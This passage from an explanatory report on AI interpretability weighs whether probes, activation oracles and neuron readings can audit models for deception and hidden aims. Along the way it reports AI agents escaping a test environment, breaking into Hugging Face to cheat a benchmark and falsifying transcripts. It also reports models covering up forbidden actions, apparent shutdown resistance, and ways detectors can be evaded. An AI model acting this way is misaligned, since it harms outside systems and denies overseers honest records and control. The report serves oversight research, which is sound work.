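| 10% | 0.5% | 29 | 14,500 tokens |
| 1% | 61% | 299 | 150,000 tokens |
| 0.1% | 95% | 2,995 | 1.5 million tokens |
| 0.01% | 99.5% | 29,956 | 15 million tokens |

An auditor needs roughly 3/p samples, so a sign that is ten times rarer takes ten times as many. Spacing the samples evenly improves the odds without more compute. In a 5,000-token response, 50 evenly spaced samples fall 100 tokens apart, so they always catch a suspicious passage of at least 100 tokens. Fifty random samples would miss a 100-token passage 36% of the time. A probe that scores every token could also show where to use the NLA, if someone has trained a probe for the right property.

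Sampling is only part of the problem. In Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' blackmail test, the NLA's descriptions did not mention the model's suspicion, even for tokens right beside where the model had written it.

To allow for this, let s be the chance that the tool registers the sign when it reads the right token. The chance of missing everything becomes:

(1 − p × s)^n

If a sign appears in 1% of a transcript (p) and the tool detects it half the time (s), 50 samples will miss it 78% of the time. Extra compute solves this sampling problem, but if the tool can't detect the sign at all (s = 0), the auditor will find nothing even by checking the entire transcript.

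The same arithmetic applies to whole conversations. If a model does something dangerous in one conversation in a million, an audit of 10,000 conversations would have a 99% chance of containing no example, even if the tools analyzed every token perfectly. A product with 100 million conversations a day would produce about 100 examples daily.

### Whether neurons are readable without a dictionary

Concept coverage would be much easier to measure if the model's own neurons were readable. Anyone with the weights can count the neurons, whereas nobody knows how many concepts a model has, and there would be no need to train a dictionary. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that most neurons can be understood directly and that the field had misread its best evidence for superposition. Cammarata had earlier helped develop the study of single neurons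 at OpenAI.

One neuron in InceptionV1, an early image-recognition model, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and became a standard example of a neuron that mixes unrelated things. *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, reports that Cammarata now thinks the neuron detects a V shape common to both. Researchers had also found almost no readable neurons in the model's last layer. When Cammarata retrained the model with newer architectural improvements, but the same size and data, 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were readable too. Smaller versions had a single neuron for cars where a larger one had several for different kinds of car, but they did not mix unrelated things.

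The evidence for language models is more preliminary. A neuron's output can be positive or negative, and Cammarata counts each sign as a "pole". Cammarata estimates that about 90% of poles in Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, have one main job, 7% have two related ones, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood. In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI judged only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

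Cammarata attributes the change to better tools, newer models, and a pattern that earlier researchers mistook for disorder. A neuron may start with one job and add related ones during training. One neuron first responded to the letters "iy", later to "diy" as well, and eventually to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Tools can also make a neuron look disordered when it isn't. A neuron for the Titanic seemed to have unrelated jobs, but in many of those cases it was detecting that the next word would be "boat". The tool missed this because it looked only at the preceding text.

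Each of these explanations is plausible on its own, but a determined reader can find a connection between almost any two uses of a neuron. Cammarata acknowledges that the 90% figure depends on what counts as one job and on which activations are weak enough to ignore.

The companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), is more systematic. It reports three kinds of test on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This mixture-of-experts model sends each token to a few of its many groups of neurons, called experts.

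Setting the weakest 92.2% of expert activations to zero on each token raised the model's loss by only 2.9%, so its predictions seem to depend mostly on a small set of strong activations. The researchers then traced which earlier parts of the model drive each neuron and which later parts use its output, and sorted these patterns into groups called modes. Most neurons had a single mode, or one that mattered far more than the rest.

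In the last set of tests, AI agents wrote a description of each neuron. From the description alone, a judge model could tell with 95% accuracy whether a passage would activate the neuron, when the alternatives were random text. The judge could also write text that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. In another test, the researchers removed a neuron's strong activations and substituted values predicted from the description, which repaired 73% of the damage that this method could repair.

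The third task is the most convincing, because the description had to be good enough to stand in for the neuron. Telling the passages that activate a neuron most strongly from random text is much easier, since most random text is unrelated to the neuron and even a vague description would often be enough. All three results concern strong activations. A neuron's weaker or rarer uses are harder to describe, and they may include the ones an auditor cares about. For example, one neuron in the paper responds mainly to Colorado but in rare cases to tornadoes.

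Independent work supports part of the case. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that circuits made of plain neurons are as compact as circuits made of SAE latents. About 100 neurons were enough to control a model's behaviour on one grammar task. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) reports that many transcoder features are copies of single neurons. The remaining features change from one training run to the next, which makes them look less like real parts of the model, but they also represent many recognisable concepts that have no neuron of their own. Neurons may therefore be a good basis for explaining a model's computations but miss some of its concepts.

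Some neurons are hard to capture in a single description. *DUNE* (2026) gives examples from a very small Gemma model, including a neuron that responds to passages about chemistry, biology and software. The method split this neuron into 19 parts with more specific patterns. In *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, Shafran, Geiger and Geva study groups of neurons instead, because single neurons often encode several concepts. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey from November 2026, also describes single neurons as often encoding several concepts.

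*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) is the most useful check on Goodfire's numbers so far. It repeated the first test on 23 open models, keeping the allowed rise in loss at 2.9% and measuring how many neurons each model had to keep. The share was smaller in larger models, falling from 37.9% to 21.5% across the Gemma 3 family. But larger models have so many more neurons that the number needed for each token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000.

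If each of those 286,000 neurons had a perfect 20-word description, the descriptions for a single token would total 5.7 million words. An investigator can ignore nearly all of them when asking a narrow question, as the 100-neuron grammar circuit shows, but not when trying to account for everything the model did on that token.

inneratom-ai also found that the choice of neurons affected Goodfire's result. The original test left one always-active expert untouched. Counting that expert, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule, not 7.8%. In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from the way the model sorts tokens before they reach an expert. inneratom-ai has not yet checked this in the model that Goodfire used.

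testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, asks which texts Goodfire's results rest on. Safety researchers want to explain behaviour in unfamiliar situations, so descriptions that work on ordinary documents may not be enough. The post suggests trying the method on nonsense, on attacks designed to defeat a model's safeguards, and on patterns that the model has to learn within the prompt. This is an objection about input coverage, and testing it should be fairly easy.

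Two well-known researchers dismissed the larger claim when the essay appeared. Chris Potts of Stanford University considered it little more than a hunch that doesn't make the underlying problems any easier, according to *Media Monitor*. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how a leading model works, and objected that the essay would give the public unrealistic ideas about the field. Nanda found the work interesting, but it didn't significantly change his views.

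Potts's complaint was fairer in October than it is now, since the companion paper has supplied tests that other people can repeat. Hilton's figure is hard to assess because nobody knows the total it is a percentage of. It also doesn't contradict Cammarata's 90%. Cammarata is counting neurons whose main function someone can name, while Hilton's organisation, according to *Returning to ARC*, is looking for mechanistic explanations good enough to detect and fix misalignment. Someone could name the function of every neuron in a model and still not know how hundreds of thousands of them together produce a decision. Cammarata accepts that combinations of neurons remain an open question and that some people have taken the essay's claims too far.

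Goodfire has a commercial interest in the outcome because its business is interpretability. OpenAI explored buying the company for more than $5 billion, according to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, took a particular interest in Cammarata's work during the talks. Goodfire is also one of four outside organisations that assess OpenAI's models and safeguards from inside the company, according to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. These ties are a good reason to give more weight to replications like inneratom-ai's, though they don't make the results wrong. Such replications are possible because Goodfire tested an open model.

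### When a partial map is enough

Oversight doesn't always need full coverage. An investigator can show that a model contains a harmful mechanism by finding one example, however much of the model remains unexplored, but showing that it contains none requires ruling out every place where one could be.

A small calculation shows how far apart these tasks are. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden harmful aim, and that the tools never raise a false alarm. If they find the aim, the chance rises to 100%, however poor their coverage. If they find nothing, the remaining chance depends on how likely they were to detect an aim that was there:

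| Chance of detecting a real aim | Chance of a hidden aim after a clean result |
|---|---|
| 10% | 9.1% |
| 50% | 5.3% |
| 90% | 1.1% |
| 99% | 0.1% |

A tool that would catch half of all hidden aims is excellent for finding leads. But if a model has a 10% chance of having a hidden aim, a search that finds nothing lowers that chance only to about 5%. Real tools also raise false alarms, so any finding would need checking.

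Modest concept coverage could still give a high chance of detection, because a complicated plan probably involves many concepts and an auditor may need to notice only one. If a tool covers 10% of a model's concepts and a plan uses 20 concepts, the chance that the tool covers at least one of them is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. With 1% coverage, which is closer to what Amodei's guess of a billion concepts implies for Anthropic's 2024 dictionary, the chance is 18%.

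But this assumes the gaps fall at random, and they probably don't. Dictionaries tend to miss rare features, and a plan for sabotage may consist mostly of rare features. The concepts the tool does cover might also be harmless on their own. If a model manages files, an auditor learns little from seeing latents for "file", "delete" and "schedule". The NLA trained on the wrong layer of the reward-seeking model had this problem. It described many of the model's odd habits but never its motive.

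Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that networks can have redundant pathways, so a model may use a mechanism and still behave the same after an auditor deletes it. If the mechanism was harmful, the behaviour could continue through a second pathway that nobody has mapped.

Claims of absence are more convincing when they are narrow. When Anthropic's researchers gave Claude questions it could answer more or less instantly, it sometimes described a calculation it had supposedly carried out. Josh Batson, one of the researchers, told Fortune (2025) that their techniques revealed "no evidence at all of this having occurred". The researchers knew which calculation to look for and on which prompt, so a partial map of the model could still give a useful negative result, although the error nodes leave some room for doubt. To show that a model has no harmful aims at all, auditors would have no particular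 mechanism or prompt to check, so they would need high coverage of its concepts, computations and inputs all at once.

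## How far the readings can be trusted

The fourth premise is that the readings are reliable. A tool could read every token of every conversation and still mislead the people who rely on it. How much evidence of reliability they need depends on what they conclude from a reading.

### Decoding, use and control

Suppose a tool finds "Texas" in an activation. A researcher might conclude any of three things:

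- **Decoding:** someone can recover "Texas" from the activation.
- **Use:** the model relies on that information to reach its answer.
- **Control:** changing that part of the activation changes the answer.

A model can hold information that doesn't determine what it does, though people often assume that if information can be decoded from a model, the model uses it. In *Committed Before Reasoning*, Jo (2026) told Qwen3-8B, a small open model, that someone wanted to wash their car at a car wash 100 metres away, and asked whether to walk or drive. The car has to be there, so the answer is to drive, but the model recommended walking in 194 of 210 runs.

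Jo then read the activations from just before the recommendation with an activation oracle, a model that answers questions about activations. The oracle answered "walk" in 10 of the 16 runs where the model went on to recommend walking, and in 5 of the 6 where it recommended driving. On unrelated text it answered "walk" only 17% of the time. The activations probably held something about walking, but the oracle's answer did not predict the final recommendation. Jo suggests that walking is the model's default, which longer reasoning occasionally overrides. The samples are tiny, so this is weak evidence.

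Control doesn't prove use either. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a counterexample by Makelov and colleagues (2024), and a toy version needs only two numbers per activation. The first number is 1 for Texas and −1 for California, but no later part of the model responds to it. The second number is always 0, though the answer would change if it weren't. A researcher now tries to move "Texas" into the California prompt along a diagonal direction that mixes the two numbers:

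California activation + edit = (−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1)

The second number is now 1, so the answer changes and the edit appears to have succeeded. But the model never used the first number, and the edit changed the answer through a pathway that had been inactive.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran into these difficulties when they tested an NLA on a rhyme. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", which the model normally follows with a line ending in "rabbit". The NLA's description at the line break mentioned a rabbit, before the model had written any of the second line.

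The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the description. They steered the model at the line break with the difference between the two versions, as in the earlier reward experiment. With a strong enough edit, the model stopped rhyming with "rabbit" and most often ended on "mouse" or "house". But the steering worked only about half the time, and some of the lines were odd, such as one that ended "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

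This is good evidence of decoding and partial evidence of control. The evidence of use is weaker, because the edit contained the word "mouse" and may simply have made that word more likely. The reward experiment avoided this problem. A more precise test is to replace the whole activation with one rebuilt from the edited description. This had no effect on Opus 4.6 but worked consistently on Claude 3.5 Haiku, with an NLA for the layer where earlier research had located the rhyme planning. The failed edit doesn't rule out use, because the plan in Opus 4.6 may matter more at a different layer or may be spread across several tokens.

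### Errors in plain-English readings

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied the NLA's false statements by having another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, pick out the checkable claims in the NLA's descriptions and compare them with the original text. One description of a passage about Korean historical records named a particular chronicle, the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, which the passage didn't mention. Many errors were of this kind. Claims about the theme were right more often than claims about specific details, and most false claims were at least related to the text.

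Claims that appeared at several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. Deleting a true claim damaged the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to use for checking any single claim. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, so more training of the same kind probably won't remove them.

These rules of thumb come from claims about the text, which anyone can check, and may not hold for claims about what the model intends. In one test, a user asked Opus 4.6 to do a sum with a code tool that testers had rigged to return 492. The model reported the correct answer, 491, and didn't mention the discrepancy. The NLA's descriptions at the token where the model gave its answer referred to deception, but those at earlier tokens didn't.

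An auditor who looked only at that token might have reported a plan to deceive. The researchers concluded that the model had computed 491 in advance and detected the mismatch only as it answered. An attribution graph supported the first conclusion, because features for numbers ending in 91 were active while the model processed the original problem.

Another weakness of activation oracles is that their answers depend on how the question is worded. Jo tested this by changing only the wording of the question at the point where the model wrote its recommendation to walk, so the answer was available to read.

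| Question to the oracle | Correct answers out of 16 |
|---|---|
| "What answer is this model going to give?" | 2 |
| "What is the model recommending?" | 7 |
| "Is the model going to say walk or drive?" | 11 |

An oracle that finds nothing is therefore hard to interpret unless the same wording has already worked on a case with a known answer.

*Current activation oracles are hard to use* describes tests of the publicly released oracles for Qwen3 models on safety-related tasks. In one set of 77 readings, 49.4% of the answers were vague or generic. When the researchers asked the oracle for the answer the model was about to give to a sum, it gave "10" and "12" for every problem, including ones where the true answers were 138 and −8,369.

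Another test used problems with a missing fact, such as a question about a swimming pool that didn't give its length and width. The researchers found 54 neutral fragments of text, such as "That means we only need to", and gave the oracle the activations for the same words from a complete problem and an incomplete one. In 53 of the 54 cases, the oracle classified both problems the same way. This suggests that it was mostly reconstructing nearby words, which was the task in about 600,000 of its million training examples. But the oracles did better than a reader of the text on some tasks. For example, one detected slight steering towards pirate talk before the model's writing had visibly changed.

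The conference paper on this work, *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, reports that oracles confidently make things up when pressed for specifics. Their confidence does not help identify these fabrications. In *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) tested four oracles on models trained to hint at a secret word without writing it. The oracles named the word correctly in 17 to 65% of samples. For a model hiding the word "blue", one oracle stated 100% confidence in both a correct answer and a wrong one.

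Asking the question 20 times and counting how often the same answer came back worked much better, giving 75% for the correct answer and 10% for the wrong one. The best results came from giving the oracle all 20 possible words and having it score each, but an auditor looking for a hidden aim seldom has such a list.

Newer oracles may be somewhat better. *Building Better Activation Oracles* reports that better training data modestly but significantly reduced vagueness and false statements. But in *When activation oracles learn not to read*, fine-tuning made oracles confidently miss a concept that a linear probe could still find inside them.

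### Probes on unfamiliar data

A linear probe produces only a score, so it can't invent details. Its main weakness is that it may learn the wrong property from its training examples. Researchers usually measure a deception probe by its AUROC, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen deceptive example above a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect probe scores 1.

Early results were very good. In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained a probe on pairs of identical factual statements, one following an instruction to be honest and the other an instruction to be deceptive. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) reports that this probe scored above 0.96 on tests that included concealed insider trading. The 2026 team tried the same method on a smaller model, Gemma 2 9B, with ten sets of deceptive and honest answers. The probe averaged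 0.689 and scored 0.374 on one set, which is worse than guessing.

In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained a probe on role-played deception and tested it on lies about insider trading and on deliberate underperformance. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) also compares familiar and unfamiliar data.

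| Study | AUROC on the kind of data used in training | AUROC on unfamiliar data |
|---|---|---|
| Natarajan and colleagues | at least 0.993 on nine of ten sets | 0.721 on average for the best single probe |
| Yoo and Skapars | 0.869 to 0.950 | 0.606 to 0.874 |
| *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* | up to 1.000 | 0.722 at best |

The high scores in the middle column show that the activations contain the information, but the probes learn a direction that doesn't carry over. Yoo and Skapars had a language model describe the main directions in their training data and pick those most likely to apply elsewhere. Limiting a probe to these directions raised its score from 0.706 to 0.881 on one insider-trading set, but only from 0.606 to 0.662 on underperformance.

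Probes sometimes learn something quite simple instead of truthfulness. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) asked a model "What is 7+6?" and told it to put the answer in square brackets. They compared "(13)", which is true but breaks the formatting rule, with "[11]", which is false but follows it. A probe that had learned to detect obedience would score the false answer as more truthful. They built two similar tests, one in which the false answer was more likely and one in which it matched the belief of a character the model was playing. All eight earlier probes failed at least one of the three tests.

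Their own probe, trained on simple facts that included answers at odds with the instructions, passed all three. So better training data can remove a false cue once someone has identified it. Larger models may help too. The probes in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* reached only 0.706 on role-playing data, while an earlier probe on the much larger Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.964 on the same data.

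Natarajan and colleagues recommend training separate probes for particular kinds of deception. Choosing the best probe in hindsight for each of their ten sets raised the average to 0.797. Their advice is sensible for a developer with a specific threat in mind, but it doesn't help much with a threat nobody has foreseen.

### The missing answer key

All these scores assume that someone knows which examples are deceptive. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that nobody knows this for the most worrying kind, strategic deception, in which a model tries to create a false belief to achieve something. To recognise it, a researcher has to know the model's beliefs and goals.

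A model that developers have trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice may only be reacting to the name, as an opossum plays dead when threatened. Role-play can also be mistaken for dishonesty. One test in MASK, a benchmark for honesty, casts the model as a secret service agent who could hide a security breach from the president. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a false assurance, but it also wrote stage directions about its rigid posture and steady voice. MASK would count this as dishonest, although the model seems to have treated the prompt as fiction.

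A prompt may also change what a model believes. When the researchers told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, they found it very difficult to make Gemini drop the claim. If the prompt changed Gemini's belief about itself, Gemini wasn't lying when it said it was Qwen.

Some of these problems have workarounds, but the workarounds have drawbacks. Von Klinski and colleagues count a statement as a lie if it contradicts what the model consistently says as an ordinary assistant. Researchers can check this, but the definition also counts a model as lying when it plays a flat-earther at a user's request. Researchers could instead label as deceptive only the cases where the model writes down its intention to deceive. That would leave out unwritten deception, which reading the model's internals should be most useful for detecting.

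Researchers can also train a model to misbehave, as in the auditing games, but they still have to establish what it believes after fine-tuning changes its behavior. Fine-tuning may also make the trained behavior too easy to detect. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) shows that training on a narrow topic leaves strong marks in a model's activations, which simple tools can read even on the first few tokens of random text. An aim that emerged gradually in ordinary training might leave no such marks.

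Detectors developed on simple lies might work well on strategic ones, and Smith and colleagues don't claim that they will fail. But nobody can currently show that they do work, and a developer would want that evidence before delaying a release because of a detector's reading.

### Rare problems and false alarms

Even a detector with known error rates can be nearly useless on its own if the problem is rare. Suppose 1 transcript in 100,000 is harmful, and a detector catches 90% of the harmful ones but also flags 1% of the rest. Ten million transcripts would include 100 harmful ones. The detector would flag 90 of them, along with 99,999 harmless ones:

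share of alerts that are real = 90 ÷ (90 + 99,999) ≈ 0.09%

At a 1% false alarm rate, a reviewer would have to read about 1,100 alerts to find one real case. The rate would have to fall to about 0.0009% for half the alerts to be real.

This hypothetical detector is also much better than the probes above were on unfamiliar data. If the scores of harmful and harmless transcripts follow bell curves of equal width, a detector needs an AUROC of about 0.995 to catch 90% of the harmful ones with a 1% false alarm rate. At the same false alarm rate, a probe with an AUROC of 0.95 would catch half of them, and one with an AUROC of 0.72 would catch about 7%.

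A second check on the flagged transcripts can greatly change how reliable the alerts are. The table assumes that every check has the same error rates as the first, and that an alert counts only if all checks agree.

| Checks | Harmful transcripts caught, out of 100 | False alerts | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 90 | 99,999 | 0.09% |
| Two, independent | 81 | 1,000 | 7.5% |
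| Three, independent | 73 | 10 | 88% |
| Two, where the second repeats a fifth of the first's false alarms | 81 | 20,000 | 0.4% |

In the last row, "independent" means that the second check is no more likely to raise a false alarm on a harmless transcript the first has flagged than on any other harmless transcript. This is often untrue in practice, because whatever sets off one detector in a harmless transcript can also set off another. For example, two probes trained on the same honest and dishonest instructions would probably both react to role-play.

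A probe and a model that reads the text are a better pair because their mistakes tend to differ. An attacker can still look for requests that get past both, and Kramár and colleagues say their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence. The most independent checks use evidence from outside the model, such as the results of running the code it wrote or searching its training data.

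The base rate also depends on which transcripts people search. If investigators search a group in which one transcript in ten is harmful, 91% of the original detector's alerts are correct. A detector that is useless for monitoring all traffic could therefore still be very useful in an investigation.

### Nanda's case for several imperfect safeguards

In May 2025 Neel Nanda argued that interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI. He had once believed that it offered a realistic path to highly reliable safeguards, by which he means something like a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe. The usual argument for that belief is that a deceptive model can easily give the right answers, but its internal states are much harder to fake. Nanda thinks this argument holds behavioural tests to a standard that interpretability can't meet either.

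His argument has six premises, and the evidence since then supports some of them better than others.

1. **The tools miss things.** Dictionaries leave part of each activation unexplained, and people can misread the features they do find. This still holds, although single neurons may turn out to be more readable than Nanda assumed.
2. **Progress is hard to measure.** Nobody has a true account of a large model to compare an explanation with. The trouble with labelling deception is one example.
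3. **Models have a long tail.** Alongside some tidy mechanisms, they contain a mass of special cases and half-learned habits. Nanda's guess is that deception would be in the tidy part, but he isn't sure.
4. **It is very hard to prove a negative.** Nobody knows whether understanding even 99% of a model would be enough to rule out deception.
5. **The best results come from small or old models.** Nanda expected AI labour to help solve this, at the price of more errors. The premise is weaker now that Anthropic has used NLAs in audits of its large commercial models.
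6. **A capable model might hide from the tools.** Training a model against a detector can weaken the detector, because the model may learn to avoid the alarm without giving up the behaviour.

Participants discussing the fourth premise considered whether someone who understood 99.9% of a model could run only that part and leave any deceptive mechanism behind. Nanda thought this might work under a strict enough definition of understanding. But a dictionary's reconstruction can carry information that nobody has noticed, and parts that each make sense might do something unexpected together. His main doubt was whether anyone could understand that much of a model. Another participant said that no explanation so far had accounted for more than 20 to 50% of even the tiny parts of a model it addressed.

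A different reply proposed a less demanding goal. If models tend either to fake good behaviour or to help improve their own aims, it might be enough to learn whether deception is high and rising or low and falling. That would take far less work than a complete search, but nobody has tested the assumption that models tend towards one or the other.

One reader cited the deception probes of 2025, which had a reported accuracy of 95 to 99%. Nanda replied that he would be shocked if probes gave more than 99% confidence on unfamiliar data and new generations of models. The results from 2026 are well below that level.

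Nanda was probably too hopeful about the alternatives to interpretability. He thought reading a model's chain of thought was a more promising first step. A critic replied that the models people most need to control may reason in ways nobody can read, and the decline in monitorability during 2026 has strengthened that reply. Another commenter pointed out that companies work hard to make their products sound friendly. A product's words may therefore be a worse guide to its aims than a research model's, which would make its internals comparatively more valuable.

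None of this makes the readings highly reliable. Nanda doubts that any current method will be highly reliable, though he allows that large numbers of AI researchers might find something better. For now, he would combine several imperfect safeguards, using interpretability in supporting roles such as screening traffic and suggesting explanations for strange behaviour.

On this view, an interpretability tool doesn't have to be more accurate than the other safeguards to be useful, as long as it catches some of what they miss. Suppose a behavioural test misses 20% of deceptive models and an interpretability tool misses 50%. If their failures are independent, only 10% of deceptive models get past both. If the tool catches only models that the test would have caught anyway, the figure stays at 20%. To find out which case is closer to the truth, researchers would have to try the test and the tool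 on models that deceive strategically, but they have no examples they can label with confidence.

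## Whether the tools can be ready in time

The fifth premise is that the tools will be good enough before people have to make the decisions that depend on them. The deadline therefore varies with the decision. A developer that plans to release a model next month needs tools that already work on that model, while a government planning rules for 2032 can wait for tools that nobody has built yet.

### Inventing a tool and adapting it

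Two separate delays can make a tool late. Researchers first have to find a method that works at all, which may take years. They then have to adapt it to each new model, which may take weeks, and investigators need time to use it. For a decision about a particular model:

latest start = decision date − time to adapt the tool − time to use it

If adapting the method takes three weeks and the investigation takes two, both the method and the finished model have to exist five weeks before the decision. These numbers are illustrative, but five weeks is a long time at the current pace of releases. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and by 17 November the research group Epoch AI was comparing its successor with Anthropic's newest model in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* A monitoring tool that arrived five weeks after each release would be unavailable for about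 half the time between releases.

Developers have some ways to shorten the adaptation. Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) seemed to keep working on differently fine-tuned versions of a model, so a developer might train one before the model's last stages of training. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) tests a model's own neurons as detectors, which requires no training or labelled examples. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search picked neurons whose descriptions and effects matched the property to be detected. These neurons generally found harmful text better than a keyword search did, though usually less well than trained classifiers. They might be good enough for a new model's first weeks, until its probes are ready.

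Interpretability methods can develop quickly. Anthropic used NLAs in its audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before it published the technique in May 2026. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew et al., 2026) introduced the Jacobian lens on 6 July, and by October Ayonrinde and Lindsey had a more reliable version that could replace it directly.

But a tool that exists may still not be in use when it matters. In July 2026, OpenAI agents working on a cybersecurity benchmark escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI later concluded that its existing chain-of-thought monitor would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach, but it was not running. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) reviews the published reports and finds no sign that anyone read the model's internals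 during or after the incident.

Investigators from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, spent six days at OpenAI and worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts. The agents had looked into how to falsify those transcripts, and METR found successful small alterations in roughly 7% of the ones it evaluated. Evidence from activations would have been useful here, but the investigators could not query the main model, and OpenAI told them its own researchers couldn't either. A developer that wants to examine a model's internals after an incident has to keep the model available.

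The agents had broken in to find out how to cheat on the benchmark. On 17 September, Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) presented probes that detect this kind of cheating in real time. This was about two months after the July incident, which is quick for research but too late to have helped.

### The 2027 target

In April 2025 Amodei set the goal that "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027, one of the field's few dated targets. As of early December 2026, four weeks remained if "by 2027" means the start of the year, or almost thirteen months if it means the end.

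Amodei said a "brain scan" should find tendencies to lie or seek power, weaknesses that attackers could exploit, and the model's cognitive strengths and weaknesses. The tools are closest to this target on misuse, where several companies already use probes to screen live traffic. They are much further away on lying, since the best single deception probe averaged an AUROC of only about 0.72 on unfamiliar data. In the best published result on hidden aims, an automated auditor identified one planted motive in 12 to 15% of attempts.

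Another gap, which Google DeepMind's team reported in December 2025, is that most mechanistic methods explain a single pass through the model, which produces one token, while models now reason and act over many thousands of tokens. One workaround the team describes is to measure how much each sentence in a model's reasoning matters. They rerun the model 100 times from just before a sentence and 100 times from just after it, then compare how often the model reaches the right answer. Doing this for every sentence in a 200-sentence chain would take about 20,000 reruns, and the result shows which sentences mattered but not what happened inside the model.

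On this evidence, the target was not met by December 2026. By the end of 2027, it could still be met for a few well-defined kinds of misuse, but it is unlikely to be met for hidden aims. Nobody can say exactly how close the field is, because nobody has a list of a model's problems to check whether the tools detect "most" of them.

Anthropic has shown that it can meet a safety deadline when it defines success in advance. In February 2026 it committed to building, by January 2027, an internal method for getting past its chemical and biological weapons filters that was at least as good as all the outside participants in its bug bounty combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that it finished in October, with an automated system that it compared against several months of bounty results. Interpretability tools could have a similar test, for example telling models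 with planted problems from clean ones. A scored target like this would be an improvement, even though planted problems may be easier to find than natural ones.

### Two changes of strategy

The two best-known industry teams have moved away from the research that Amodei's target seemed to call for. Google DeepMind's team announced on 1 December 2025, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, that it was turning from reverse-engineering to measurable problems.

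The same post recommends that researchers check their work against a proxy task, a measurable stand-in for the eventual goal. It suggests starting with the simplest methods, such as prompting the model, reading its chain of thought, steering or probing, and designing something more elaborate only if those fail. It also allows researchers to explore for a limited time.

The team's main reason was that elaborate methods kept failing to outperform simpler ones. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) had done worse than linear probes, and Nanda's *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* also cites cases in which simple steering did better than complex methods. Sometimes the researchers didn't need to examine the model's internals at all. When Gemini 2.5 Pro appeared to resist being shut down in the middle of a task, they read its reasoning and rewrote the instructions to say that the shutdown took priority.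 The resistance disappeared, which suggested that the model had been confused about its instructions rather than trying to preserve itself.

Explanations also have to meet a lower standard under the new strategy. Google DeepMind's researchers imagine a model that inserts a security flaw into the code that monitors it. They want to know whether the model was scheming or made a mistake, because they would respond very differently in each case. They describe the aim as "narrow incrimination rather than universal exoneration". They think interpretability is good at producing unexpected insights but weak on completeness and precision.

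Anthropic followed on 3 December 2026 with *Interpretability team priorities update*, in which Lindsey (2026) writes that the team's main focus had been a long-term attempt to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable parts. Over the past year, the team has shifted towards work likely to affect safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, which means by June 2028 at the latest.

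Anthropic's team changed course mostly because its colleagues needed help now, whereas Google DeepMind's did so mostly because of disappointing results from its ambitious methods. Anthropic's models have attacked real people and systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and someone has to find out why and explain it to the public. These investigations often depend on what the model was "thinking" when it acted. Written reasoning is becoming a poorer guide to that, and Lindsey cites Claude Mythos 5.2, which is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its steps.

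In the update, Lindsey writes of the urgency of "improving, evaluating, and deploying" white-box monitoring, which suggests that Anthropic is still developing the method. Sina's *深度解读｜Anthropic可解释性研究转向* (2026), a Chinese summary of the update, says more explicitly that Anthropic considers current white-box methods too unreliable to be the main line of defence, though they can already catch some problems that black-box monitoring might miss. The probes that Anthropic runs on live traffic are a partial exception, but they are designed to detect users who want help with weapons, not a model with bad aims of its own.

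### Hendrycks and Hiscott's objection

In May 2025, Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott argued in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* that trying to explain models from their smallest parts upwards is unlikely to succeed, however much time researchers have.

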